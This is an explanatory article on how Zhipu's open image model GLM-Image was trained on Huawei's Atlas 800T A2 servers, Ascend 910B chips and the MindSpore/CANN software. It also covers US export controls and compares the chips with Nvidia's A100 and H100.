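# Training GLM-Image on Huawei Ascend Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore

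## The January 2026 announcement and its background

GLM-Image is an AI model that creates and edits images from written instructions. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released it on 14 January 2026 and published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. The release drew attention mostly for the hardware, because Zhipu said it had trained the model on servers and software from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, when nearly all large models were trained on Nvidia chips.

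The model has two parts, according to Zhipu AI's model card, *GLM-Image*. An autoregressive module with 9 billion parameters produces the layout and meaning of a picture as a sequence of tokens, and a diffusion decoder with 7 billion parameters turns those tokens into a detailed image. Zhipu released the model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Its developer documentation, also titled *GLM-Image*, lists a price of $0.015 per picture for customers who prefer not to run the model themselves. GLM-Image is strongest at rendering text in pictures. On CVTG-2K, a test with several pieces of text in one image, it got 91% of words right, the best score in Zhipu's comparison. On DPG-Bench, which tests whether a picture matches a long description of several objects, it scored 84.78, while Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, scored 88.32. When Zhipu and Huawei call GLM-Image "state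 of the art", they mean in text rendering among open models.

Zhipu said it had used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 server and the MindSpore framework, and that GLM-Image was the first state-of-the-art multimodal model (one that handles both text and images) in China to complete training on domestic chips, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions* (2026). A short notice the same day, TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026), described the model as "fully trained" on such chips, from data preparation onwards. MindSpore's own post, *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), uses similar wording in its introduction, but its more detailed sentence about the server mentions only the autoregressive half of the model. tech360.tv reported that a Zhipu spokesperson hoped the work would be a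 "valuable reference" for others exploring domestic computing power.

### What training involves

A neural network such as GLM-Image is a long chain of arithmetic, most of it matrix multiplication. The result depends on the network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out more or less useless and improve through training. In each training step the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula compares its output with the correct output to give a single number, the loss. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This is the parameter's gradient. Finally an optimiser shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is:

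new parameter = old parameter − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the shift. A large run repeats the step many thousands of times.

Pre-training is the main phase and normally takes most of the computing. In this phase, an autoregressive model learns to predict the next token, a small unit of text or image, at each position in a sequence. Post-training follows and uses much less data. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model on selected examples of good output, and continues with reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own outputs and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The MindSpore project says its software sped up data processing, pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for GLM-Image. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

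News reports about Chinese chips often blur training and inference, because a model can be said to "run on" a chip in either case. At inference, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires backpropagation, which takes about four more, for a total of about six. A module with 9 billion parameters therefore needs about 18 billion operations per token at inference and 54 billion in training, and a training run processes a vast number of tokens.

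Memory is the harder constraint. Inference requires enough memory for the parameters, which take up 18 gigabytes for the same module at two bytes each, plus some working space. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, also requires storing the gradients, a more precise copy of every parameter and two running averages for each. A common set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 gigabytes in total, not counting intermediate results. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in the years before GLM-Image, has 80 gigabytes. Developers therefore split training across many chips, which have to exchange data at every step, so a slow connection or faulty chip can hold up the rest.

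Inference can require much less hardware than training. GitCode's *GLM-Image*, a setup guide on a Chinese code-hosting site, gives instructions for running the model on a single card of an Atlas 800I A2, a Huawei inference server. On GPUs, Zhipu requires either one with more than 80 gigabytes of memory or several together, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses semantic tokens to teach AI the difference between a face and a font*. The model card also describes a slower mode that needs about 23 gigabytes. Inference doesn't involve gradients, an optimiser or hundreds of synchronised chips, so a working inference guide is weak evidence that anyone could train the model on the same family of chips.

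### Why Nvidia was the default

An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. It has many small arithmetic units that multiply and add at the same time, which suits matrices because most of the products do not depend on each other. A server's ordinary processor is good at running varied instructions that do depend on one another. Nvidia's accelerators are called graphics processing units (GPUs) because the company first designed them to draw video games. Huawei's are called neural processing units (NPUs), and it sells them under the name Ascend.

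Nvidia's position in training rests on software at least as much as on chips. In 2007 it released CUDA, a toolkit that let programmers use its GPUs for general computation. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two Nvidia gaming cards and won a major competition by a wide margin, and the field moved to GPUs. The frameworks researchers now use to define networks, above all PyTorch, were developed on top of CUDA. When a researcher writes a matrix multiplication in PyTorch, the framework sends an operator (one unit of computation) to the chip, and a small program written for that kind of chip carries it out. Nvidia and its users have spent nearly two decades writing and correcting such programs. New methods tend to appear for CUDA first, which gives other researchers a reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

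Google, which trains its models on chips it designs, was the main exception to the reliance on Nvidia. Chinese developers had also long used CUDA and depended on Nvidia GPUs in many data centres, as Tech Wire Asia (2025) noted. Even the GLM-Image sample code on Zhipu AI's model card still loads the model onto a device named "cuda".

A laboratory that gives up Nvidia chips also has to replace the software that runs on them. It needs a fast, numerically correct program for each operator in its model, written for the new chip, as well as software to move data between chips and a framework to run it all. Huawei's counterparts are CANN, which does the low-level work of CUDA, and MindSpore, which replaces PyTorch. Zhipu could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, and few laboratories that could would take on this work.

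### Export controls and the Entity List

US export controls affected Zhipu in two ways. The broader controls apply to the product, whoever the buyer is. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the fastest AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to slower versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. It has since both tightened and eased these rules. Invezz reported that Washington issued revised criteria for selling the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though no longer the company's best, to Chinese buyers hours before Zhipu's announcement. Zhipu had already trained GLM-Image by then, so the easing could not have influenced its choice of hardware.

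The narrower route applies to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The committee's decision on Zhipu took effect on 16 January 2025. The Federal Register notice (2025) lists Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" as an alias, and nine other companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The stated reason is that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research, but the notice gives no examples. The same rule lists an eleventh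 company, which develops lithography technology for chip factories, in a separate entry and for a different reason.

On paper, anyone who wants to supply these companies with any item subject to US export regulations, not just fast chips, needs a licence. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial". BIS describes the requirements for listed parties as supplemental to those elsewhere in the regulations, so a general relaxation of the product rules for the H200 would not allow its sale to Zhipu unless the government also granted a licence or took Zhipu off the list.

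Zhipu objected immediately. In a statement quoted in Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, it said the decision lacked a factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, since it already had all the core technology it needed. A company with customers to reassure would be expected to say this, but it could also have been partly true. The rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within China, and does not take away accelerators a company already has. But the listing made new legal purchases of Nvidia chips very unlikely, which matters more with each generation of models.

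Pressure also came from the Chinese government. The Decoder links the US restrictions to a Chinese policy of limiting purchases even of the Nvidia hardware that the US permits, to build up domestic chip production. Both favored a move to Huawei, and it is hard to say how much Zhipu acted out of necessity and how much to align with Chinese policy. After its listing, Zhipu stepped up its work with several domestic chipmakers, including Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon, according to Invezz.

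### Huawei, and the stock market

Zhipu's partnership with Huawei was public by August 2025, when Tech Wire Asia, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Zhipu had made its GLM models compatible with Huawei's Ascend chips for servers and Kirin processors for phones and laptops. Huawei had just announced that it would open-source CANN, and Zhipu said it would use CANN to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's cloud service. This kind of compatibility concerns inference, and fine-tuning is part of post-training. The statement about GLM-Image five months later went well beyond both because it also covered pre-training.

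Huawei had said in May 2025 that it trained a language model, Pangu Pro MoE, on Ascend chips. A chipmaker's engineers can easily consult the people who designed the hardware, so its success with its own chips is only limited evidence of what other laboratories could do. Zhipu's case is more informative because it was an outside customer, though it did not work alone. According to MindSpore, the Ascend and MindSpore software provided a series of optimisations for the training.

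Zhipu also had new shareholders. It had listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, six days before the release, under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The offering raised about HK$4.35 billion, and Linklaters (2026), which advised on it, called it the world's first stock market listing of a large-model developer. The company was worth about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion) after its first day of trading, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). By the day of the GLM-Image announcement, the shares had gained more than 80%, which Invezz attributed to enthusiasm for Chinese AI and domestic chips. As a newly listed company on a US blacklist, Zhipu had a strong incentive to present a Huawei-trained model favourably. That is a reason to read the statement closely, though not evidence that it was false.

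### What evidence there is

Zhipu has not published the number of chips, the length of the training run, its cost or its utilisation (the share of the chips' arithmetic speed that the training used). The direct evidence for the hardware consists of statements by Zhipu and the MindSpore project, which both had first-hand knowledge but also products to sell. *Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also cites Zhipu as the source for its statement that the hardware was all Chinese.

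The technical documentation covers the equipment better than the training run. Huawei's manuals and the MindSpore code can establish what the server contains and how the software works. Zhipu's developer documentation for *GLM-Image* covers architecture, prices and benchmark scores, but not training hardware. Anyone can use the released weights to check the model's quality and its size, which is needed to estimate how much computing the training required. The weights do not reliably show which chips the model was trained on.

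The remaining evidence is indirect. Other teams have trained models on similar Ascend chips and published their chip counts and utilisation, which can be used to judge whether a run like Zhipu's was feasible and roughly how large it had to be. Later developments help show whether Chinese laboratories kept using domestic chips after the publicity had passed. In July 2026 Zhipu completed a one-gigawatt-class data centre using only Chinese-made AI chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). An investment on that scale suggests a lasting commitment, though a data centre can be used for inference as well as training.

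## The Atlas 800T A2 server and its Ascend chips

The Atlas 800T A2 is a rack-mounted Huawei server for developing and training neural networks. It holds eight Ascend accelerators and several Kunpeng processors, Huawei's general-purpose server chips. The Kunpeng processors, called the host, run the operating system, prepare the training data and send work to the accelerators, called the devices. Huawei's product page, *Atlas 800T A2 Training Server*, lists finance, telecommunications, research and smart-city projects as typical uses, so Zhipu trained GLM-Image on a standard product rather than custom hardware.

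The Atlas 800I A2, the inference server of the same generation, uses the Kunpeng 920 as its host processor, according to Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide 08* (2025). Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* lists four Kunpeng 920s for the eight accelerators in the previous training server, and the 800T A2 very probably has a similar arrangement.

### Links inside and between servers

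The accelerators in a server can exchange data during training over two kinds of link. PCIe is the standard connection between a computer's processor and its add-on cards. HCCS, the Huawei Cache Coherence System, is Huawei's own faster link and has much the same role as Nvidia's NVLink.

In the previous generation, each server had two groups of four chips. HCCS connected the chips within each group, but traffic between the groups had to cross PCIe. Huawei's *Atlas training product* warns that a job using four chips or fewer will fail unless it stays within one group, but it excludes the Atlas 800T A2 from this kind of scheduling. The likely reason is that HCCS connects all eight chips in the A2. Huawei Cloud's *NPU Topology-aware Affinity Scheduling on a Single Node* (2025) describes this layout for the Snt9B server type, which appears to be the cloud version of the same hardware. A job there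 can use any number of chips from one to eight, regardless of their position.

Data travels between servers over RoCE, which sends it across Ethernet directly from one machine's memory to another's without occupying the processors at either end. Huawei's *Affinity Scheduling Description* lists the Atlas 800T A2 among the products that use RoCE and describes a two-layer network, in which "leaf" switches each connect a group of servers and "spine" switches connect the leaves. Huawei advises operators to keep a job under a single leaf switch where possible and otherwise to spread its traffic evenly over the spines. One scheduling mode lets only one job on each leaf use the spine, because two large jobs would slow each other down. The previous server had eight 100-gigabit-per-second network ports. Clusters of the A2 generation typically give each accelerator 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second.

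### Which chip it is

The server uses the Ascend 910B, which is easy to confuse with the later 910C, partly because Huawei often leaves out the letter. The user guide for the Atlas 800I A2 refers only to "Ascend 910" processors, and so does much of *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a system built from 910Cs.

The Atlas 800T A2 uses the 910B chip, not the newer 910C. Huawei's *Ascend Product Models* places the server in the A2 series and lists the A3 machines separately. According to Huawei's scheduling documentation, processors in A3 servers come in pairs joined by a very short link called SIO. The 910C has this paired design. *StrataCL* (2026), which describes software for moving data between 910C chips, shows a package with two dies (pieces of silicon), each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory. The A2 generation has no such pairing, and the 910B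 has 64 gigabytes in all.

Confusing the 910B with the 910C would distort any estimate of how much hardware Zhipu needed, since a 910C has roughly the capacity of two 910Bs. The counting also varies among 910C systems, so "eight NPUs" can mean quite different amounts of computing power. The CloudMatrix384 paper counts eight two-die chips in a server, while *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes a server with four chips, or eight dies.

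The 910B comes in several variants. The 910B2 has 24 cores, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, and the 910B4 has 20. Neither Zhipu nor the MindSpore project has said which variant was in the servers that trained GLM-Image. At equal clock speed, a chip with 20 cores does a sixth less arithmetic than one with 24, so not knowing the variant makes any calculation of training time less certain.

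### How the chip computes

Huawei calls its core design DaVinci. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (Wróblewski, Gottardo and Zouzias, 2025), a paper from Huawei's Zurich laboratory, describes the 910B version. Each DaVinci core has one cube core, which multiplies matrices, and usually two vector cores, which work on lists of numbers element by element, for example to add two lists or take exponentials. Each cube or vector core also has a small scalar unit, which calculates addresses and controls the order of the work, and memory transfer engines, which only move data.

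The chip multiplies large matrices in small blocks called tiles. The transfer engines copy a tile of each input matrix from the chip's main memory into buffers next to the cube unit. The cube unit multiplies the two tiles and adds the product to a running total in another buffer. When the total for that part of the output is complete, a transfer engine writes it to main memory. If the next step is a vector operation, a vector core has to fetch the result into a buffer of its own.

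The cube unit can multiply two 16×16 matrices in each clock cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). The product has 256 entries, each of which takes 16 multiplications and 16 additions, so that is 8,192 operations per cycle. This gives a simple formula for the chip's peak speed:

peak speed = number of cores × 8,192 × clock frequency

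The published peak of 376 trillion operations per second for a 24-core 910B2 implies a clock of about 1.9 gigahertz, which is ordinary for such a chip. A 20-core variant at that clock would reach about 313 trillion.

To get near the peak, a program has to keep the cube unit constantly busy. The transfer engines and the computing units take instructions from separate queues and work at the same time, so a well-written program loads the next pair of blocks while the cube unit multiplies the current pair. The programmer has to choose the block sizes and keep loading and multiplication in step, though Huawei's programming tools make the synchronization easier. On a typical desktop processor, a hardware cache would make up for some bad choices of block size, but on the first Ascend 910, as *SGEMM-cube* (2025) points out, software controls every movement between main memory and the buffers. The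 910B has a cache shared by all its cores, but programs still manage the buffers inside each core.

The 910B's cube and vector cores can exchange data only through the shared cache or main memory, and Wróblewski and colleagues warn that each transfer may add considerable overhead. The attention step of a language model, in which each token gathers information from the others, consists of a matrix multiplication, a vector operation and another matrix multiplication, so its intermediate results must move between the two types of core twice. Even the Zurich team, who work for the company that designed the chip, reached at most 37.5% of a 910B4's theoretical memory bandwidth with a program that computed running totals using all 20 cube cores. Running totals suit a matrix unit badly, so the result is a poor guide to training performance as a whole.

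### Why memory and links limit training

The first limit is memory. Training the autoregressive module takes 144 gigabytes, more than two 910Bs can hold, though two Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes each would just be enough. Spread evenly over the eight chips of one Atlas server, that comes to 18 gigabytes per chip and leaves 46 for intermediate results and working space. A model of this size therefore fits comfortably in one server, and Zhipu would have needed many servers only for speed.

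Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, is a separate limit. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ operations. With two bytes per number, reading both inputs and writing the output moves 6n² bytes, so the chip does n/3 operations per byte. A 910B2 with 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth can perform about 235 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so the matrices need to be at least about 700 numbers wide to keep the cube unit fully occupied. The large matrices in a 9-billion-parameter model are several thousand wide.

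Vector operations, by contrast, are limited by memory bandwidth. Adding two lists of numbers takes one operation for every six bytes moved. At 1.6 terabytes per second, the chip can do 0.27 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of its peak, and faster arithmetic units would make no difference. Developers therefore try to fuse several small operations into one, so that the chip moves the data to and from main memory only once.

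Link speed matters because the chips normally work on different examples and have to combine their gradients at every step. For the 9-billion-parameter module, the gradients take up 18 gigabytes. When eight chips combine them and share out the updated parameters, each sends about 31.5 gigabytes (seven-eighths of 18, twice). This takes 0.16 seconds over HCCS, which carries an estimated 196 gigabytes per second in each direction, and about one second over PCIe, which carries 32.

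That second matters more when the computation is short. Suppose each chip processes 8,192 tokens per step and performs 150 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak. Its share of the arithmetic takes about three seconds. If the chip had to wait for communication, PCIe would add a third to that time and HCCS about 5%. In practice, the wait is shorter because software sends some gradients while the chip is still calculating others. The network between servers runs at 25 gigabytes per second, about an eighth of the HCCS speed, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside each server.

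### Comparison with Nvidia's A100 and H100

Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B as a chip, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on measuring computing capacity. The paper relies on a third-party estimate of about 400 trillion operations per second, 64 gigabytes of memory, 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 392 gigabytes per second over HCCS and a power limit of 400 watts. Huawei's researchers have published more detail than appears on its product pages. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model that Huawei trained on Ascend chips, gives separate figures for the 910B1 and 910B2.

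| | Ascend 910B1 | Ascend 910B2 | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 400 | 376 | 312 | 989 |
| Memory (GB) | 64 | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.0 | 3.35 |
| Operations possible per byte moved | 222–250 | 209–235 | 153 | 295 |
| Link to other chips in the server (GB/s, both directions) | about 392 | about 392 | 600 | 900 |

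The Nvidia speeds and bandwidths come from *SGEMM-cube*, and Nvidia's A100 data sheet confirms that chip's memory size and a bandwidth of more than 2 terabytes per second. The H100's link figure follows from *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025), which reports 18 NVLink connections totaling 3,600 gigabits per second, or 450 gigabytes per second each way.

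The range for the 910B's memory bandwidth reflects disagreement between sources. Chen and colleagues give 1.8 terabytes per second, while the third-party estimate is 1.6. *StrataCL* gives 1.6 for each die of the 910C, which somewhat supports the lower figure.

The sources disagree more seriously about the links. Chen and colleagues write that Ascend chips, lacking NVLink, communicate over PCIe at 64 gigabytes per second. The chips do lack NVLink, an Nvidia product, but Huawei's own documentation shows HCCS connecting all eight chips in a server of this generation and ranks it above PCIe. *Ascend to Science* also reports much higher bandwidth over HCCS than over PCIe, although on the 910C. The estimate of 392 gigabytes per second would fit seven links of 56, one to each of the other seven chips, though Huawei Cloud calls the layout a star, which would mean a central hub. Another entry in the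 same row of the *MindVL* table also looks wrong. It gives 600 gigabytes per second for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links, while *SMC-AI* (2026) gives 400. The table's speed and memory figures agree better with other sources, so the mistake is probably confined to the links.

In its specifications, the 910B is comparable to the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. It has 20 to 28% more peak speed but less memory, less bandwidth and slower links. It has about 40% of the H100's peak speed and half its bandwidth, and a laboratory would need about 2,600 910B2s to match the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. Many laboratories had already trained models of GLM-Image's size on A100-class chips, so the 910B's specifications were sufficient. It is harder to determine how much of its peak speed the 910B can reach in a training run, which depends largely on the software.

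### What "domestic" means for this hardware

Huawei designed the 910B, but much of the silicon came from abroad. Early reports named SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as the manufacturer. In 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took a 910B apart and found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei with such chips. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq, and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer suspected of ordering on Huawei's behalf. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

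Sources of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number of dies Huawei acquired from TSMC at more than two million, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputes other parts of the CSIS account but finds its description of the stockpiling credible. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a higher total of more than 2.9 million and says the dies can be used in both the 910B and the 910C. SMIC also makes Ascend dies, but SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been far lower without the stock from TSMC.

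Nobody outside Zhipu and Huawei can say which dies were in the servers that trained GLM-Image. If Huawei built those servers in 2024 or 2025, the dies are at least as likely to have come from TSMC as from a Chinese foundry.

The memory probably came from abroad too. The 910B uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C in 2025 and found HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. This is indirect evidence for the 910B, but both chips use the same older type of HBM, and Chinese manufacturers produced very little of it in those years. Huawei could have bought it legally before the US restricted HBM sales to China. CSIS notes that news of the plan leaked in August 2024, four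 months before the restrictions took effect.

Huawei designs the Kunpeng host processor, but it runs the Arm instruction set, the basic commands that software uses to control a processor. The British company Arm developed the instruction set and licenses it to chip designers. Because Arm provides a license rather than parts, a licensee can go on making chips without further deliveries from Arm. The instruction set mainly affects software, since programs compiled for Intel and AMD processors have to be recompiled for Kunpeng.

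None of this contradicts the statement that Zhipu used no US chips, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are not American companies. "Domestic" is accurate if it means that a Chinese company designed the accelerator and sold the server, but it is doubtful as a description of where the parts came from. If the training run used TSMC dies, it would be poor evidence that China can manufacture training chips in quantity.

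### The US guidance of May 2025

The US Commerce Department's position on these chips also depends on their foreign content. On 13 May 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, which names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item covered by US export rules while knowing that someone has broken those rules in connection with it.

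The bureau argues that advanced Chinese chips are probably designed with US software or made with equipment based on US technology, which brings them under US export rules even if they never enter the United States. Sending the design files to the factory and the finished chips back to the designer therefore probably required US licences. Without those licences, making the chips broke the rules, and anyone who uses them now also risks a violation, with penalties that can include fines and imprisonment. The bureau makes an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities.

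Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the guidance mainly limits what users can claim not to have known, and adds no new prohibition. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and the bureau has now publicly said that it is. Lichtenbaum, a lawyer and former head of export administration at the department, compares this with the lists of aircraft that the bureau published in 2022, after planes had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. Officials have told industry groups that even providing software updates for computers with these chips could count as servicing them, if the software supports the chip. Lichtenbaum thinks the legal basis for such a broad reading is unclear.

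The department had first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US rules, then changed its statement to refer to "risks". China's Commerce Ministry still demanded that Washington "correct its mistakes", according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). The guidance probably changed little for Zhipu, a Chinese company that used Chinese-sold servers and was already on the Entity List. It is a greater deterrent to companies with business in the United States, which might otherwise have rented Ascend servers or written software for them.

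## CANN and MindSpore in place of CUDA and PyTorch

On paper, the 910B is about as fast as an A100, but how much of that speed a training run can use depends on the software between the researcher's Python code and the chip. GLM-Image's training used CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) in place of Nvidia's CUDA, and MindSpore, which runs on top of CANN, in place of PyTorch.

### From a line of Python to the chip

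*Dynamic Graph*, a page of MindSpore's documentation, gives the example `ops.matmul(x, y) + z`, where `x`, `y` and `z` are matrices of ones measuring 2×3, 3×4 and 2×4. Every entry of the result is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. A layer of GLM-Image does the same kind of arithmetic on far larger matrices.

The Python call passes into MindSpore's C++ code, because Python is too slow for the next steps. MindSpore then looks for a kernel, the chip-specific program for the operator. On Ascend it first tries kernels from aclNN, the faster part of CANN's operator library, according to MindSpore's compilation guide. If aclNN has no suitable kernel, MindSpore tries an older set, aclop. Some minor operations, such as working out the shape of a matrix, may have no kernel on the chip, so the host's processor does them. If MindSpore finds no kernel for the chip or the host, the program stops with an error.

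An aclNN operator takes two calls, as Huawei's *Calling Built-in CANN Operators* explains. In the first, the host checks the inputs, works out the size of the result, decides how to cut the matrices into tiles and calculates how much scratch memory the chip needs. The program then reserves that memory on the device. In the second, CANN's runtime puts the kernel into a stream, a queue of work that the chip carries out in order. The host can prepare the next operator while the chip multiplies, and only has to wait when it needs a result, for instance to print the loss.

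Below the runtime, the driver passes the commands to the hardware. The kernel's machine code loads the tiles and feeds them to the cube cores, and a second operator then adds z on the vector cores. Huawei's engineers write such kernels in Ascend C, the company's counterpart to CUDA C, and compile them with Huawei's BiSheng compiler.

This route is direct dispatch, in which the host sends each operator as the program reaches it. The alternative is to collect many operators into a graph so a compiler can rearrange them before anything runs. MindSpore does much of this itself, and CANN also has a Graph Engine that can optimise and run a graph.

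In an appendix to their *MindVL* paper, Chen and colleagues set the layers of CANN beside those of CUDA. With the two frameworks added at the top, the comparison looks like this:

| Job | Huawei's software | Counterpart on Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Define and train a network | MindSpore | PyTorch |
| Optimise and run a whole graph | Graph Engine | TensorRT |
| Supply ready-made operators | aclNN | cuDNN |
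| Exchange data between chips | HCCL | NCCL |
| Offer templates for new kernels | Ascend C, high-level | CUTLASS |
| Write kernels in detail | Ascend C, low-level | CUDA C |
| Manage memory and queues of work | Ascend runtime | CUDA runtime |
| Control the hardware | Ascend driver | Nvidia driver |

The matches in the table are approximate. Nvidia keeps plain matrix multiplication in a separate library, cuBLAS, while aclNN includes it. TensorRT is for inference, so the Graph Engine's closer counterpart for training is PyTorch's compiler. Meta, not Nvidia, created PyTorch, and a foundation with many member companies now runs it.

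### Whole graph or one operator at a time

MindSpore can run a program in two ways. The default is PyNative mode, or dynamic graph mode, in which each operator goes to the chip as soon as Python reaches it, so a programmer can stop at any line, print the values and use ordinary debugging tools. According to MindSpore's *Combination of Dynamic and Static Graphs*, the framework computes gradients by recording every operator during the forward calculation and then chaining together the reverse of each one. For a multiplication a × b, the gradient for a is the incoming gradient times b.

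The drawback is that the host has to prepare every operator separately. If each one takes 100 microseconds to prepare, the host easily stays ahead of a chip multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices, which takes about 900 microseconds at 150 trillion operations per second. But adding two matrices of that size takes only about 63 microseconds on a 910B, so in a run of such small operators the chip sits idle between them, waiting for the host.

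In Graph mode, MindSpore translates the code into a graph before running it. A programmer can switch a single function to this mode by putting `@mindspore.jit` above it. The compiler then removes repeated work and useless steps, such as adding zero. In one of MindSpore's examples, a program calls a function twice, and both calls multiply the same matrix by 0.5. The compiler copies both calls into one graph and keeps only one of the multiplications. It can also choose the order of the operators, which affects peak memory use. In the documentation's example of a graph with six kernels, one order needs 5 gigabytes at its peak and another needs 4.

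The most useful step is fusion, which joins neighbouring operators into a single kernel. This reduces memory traffic and the number of kernels the host has to launch. MindSpore's *Multi-Level Compilation Architecture* reports that fusion sped up more than 15 test networks by 15% on average. This figure comes from MindSpore's developers and compares MindSpore with itself, not with PyTorch on Nvidia chips.

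An Ascend chip contains processors for control as well as arithmetic, so in principle the host can hand over an entire graph, or even several training steps, and collect only the results. MindSpore's design overview presents this "whole-graph sinking" as a particular strength on Ascend, but it is unclear how many users can rely on it. The page with the fusion figure lists a more advanced level, O2, as "currently not implemented", while another version of MindSpore's *Multi-Level Compilation Architecture* describes O2 as running the whole graph without scheduling by the host. At the two lower levels, the host still launches kernels one by one, but it uses three queues so that it can calculate the shapes for one operator while launching another.

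Graph mode delays a function's first run while the function is compiled, and the function must be recompiled if an input that the compiler treated as a constant changes. Graph mode also doesn't support all Python syntax. Errors are harder to trace, and the documentation recommends removing the `@jit` line, finding the mistake in dynamic graph mode and then restoring the line.

MindSpore 2.9 can fuse operators automatically in dynamic mode, without building a graph first, but it came out too late for GLM-Image. Faster dispatch doesn't always raise throughput much. In a DeepSeek inference service, a MindSpore function that captures many operators and sends them together cut the average time to deliver operators from 30 to 10 milliseconds, but total throughput rose by only about 5%, presumably because most of the delivery time already overlapped with computation. MindSpore's post on GLM-Image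 mentions faster dispatch for the dynamic graph among its optimisations, so Zhipu probably did at least part of the training in dynamic mode.

### Splitting a model across chips

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds the whole model and HCCL, the Huawei Collective Communication Library, combines their gradients. However, every chip must also store the optimiser's running averages. MindSpore's optimiser parallelism saves memory by dividing these averages among the chips, but requires more communication.

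A single matrix multiplication can also be too large for one chip. Take Y = XW, where W holds the parameters, and divide it between two chips. If each chip takes half the columns of W, then

Y = [XW₁ XW₂]

and each chip calculates half the columns of the result by itself. If each takes half the rows of W, and the matching half of the columns of X, then

Y = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂

and each chip has a full-sized matrix that is only part of the sum, so HCCL has to add the two. Developers often use a column split for one layer and a row split for the next. The columns that a chip has just produced are then exactly the ones it needs, and the two layers together require one exchange in the forward calculation.

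In MindSpore, a developer can specify such splits or let the framework search for a good combination. When one operator's output is arranged differently from what the next operator needs, MindSpore adds the exchange automatically. CANN also has operators that combine a matrix multiplication with an exchange, so a chip can send finished parts of the result while it calculates the rest. MindSpore 2.11.0 added support for this in training, including the backward calculation, according to MindSpore's *Release Notes*.

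Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which would leave most of them idle if a batch went through in one piece. Developers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches that follow each other through the stages. With p stages of equal length and m micro-batches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four pipeline stages, devices are idle 75% of the time with a single batch and 20% with twelve micro-batches. In Graph mode, more micro-batches can make compilation much slower, because each adds another copy of the network to the graph. MindSpore's documentation mentions compile times of hours. The remedy is to compile the repeated part once and insert the copies at the end.

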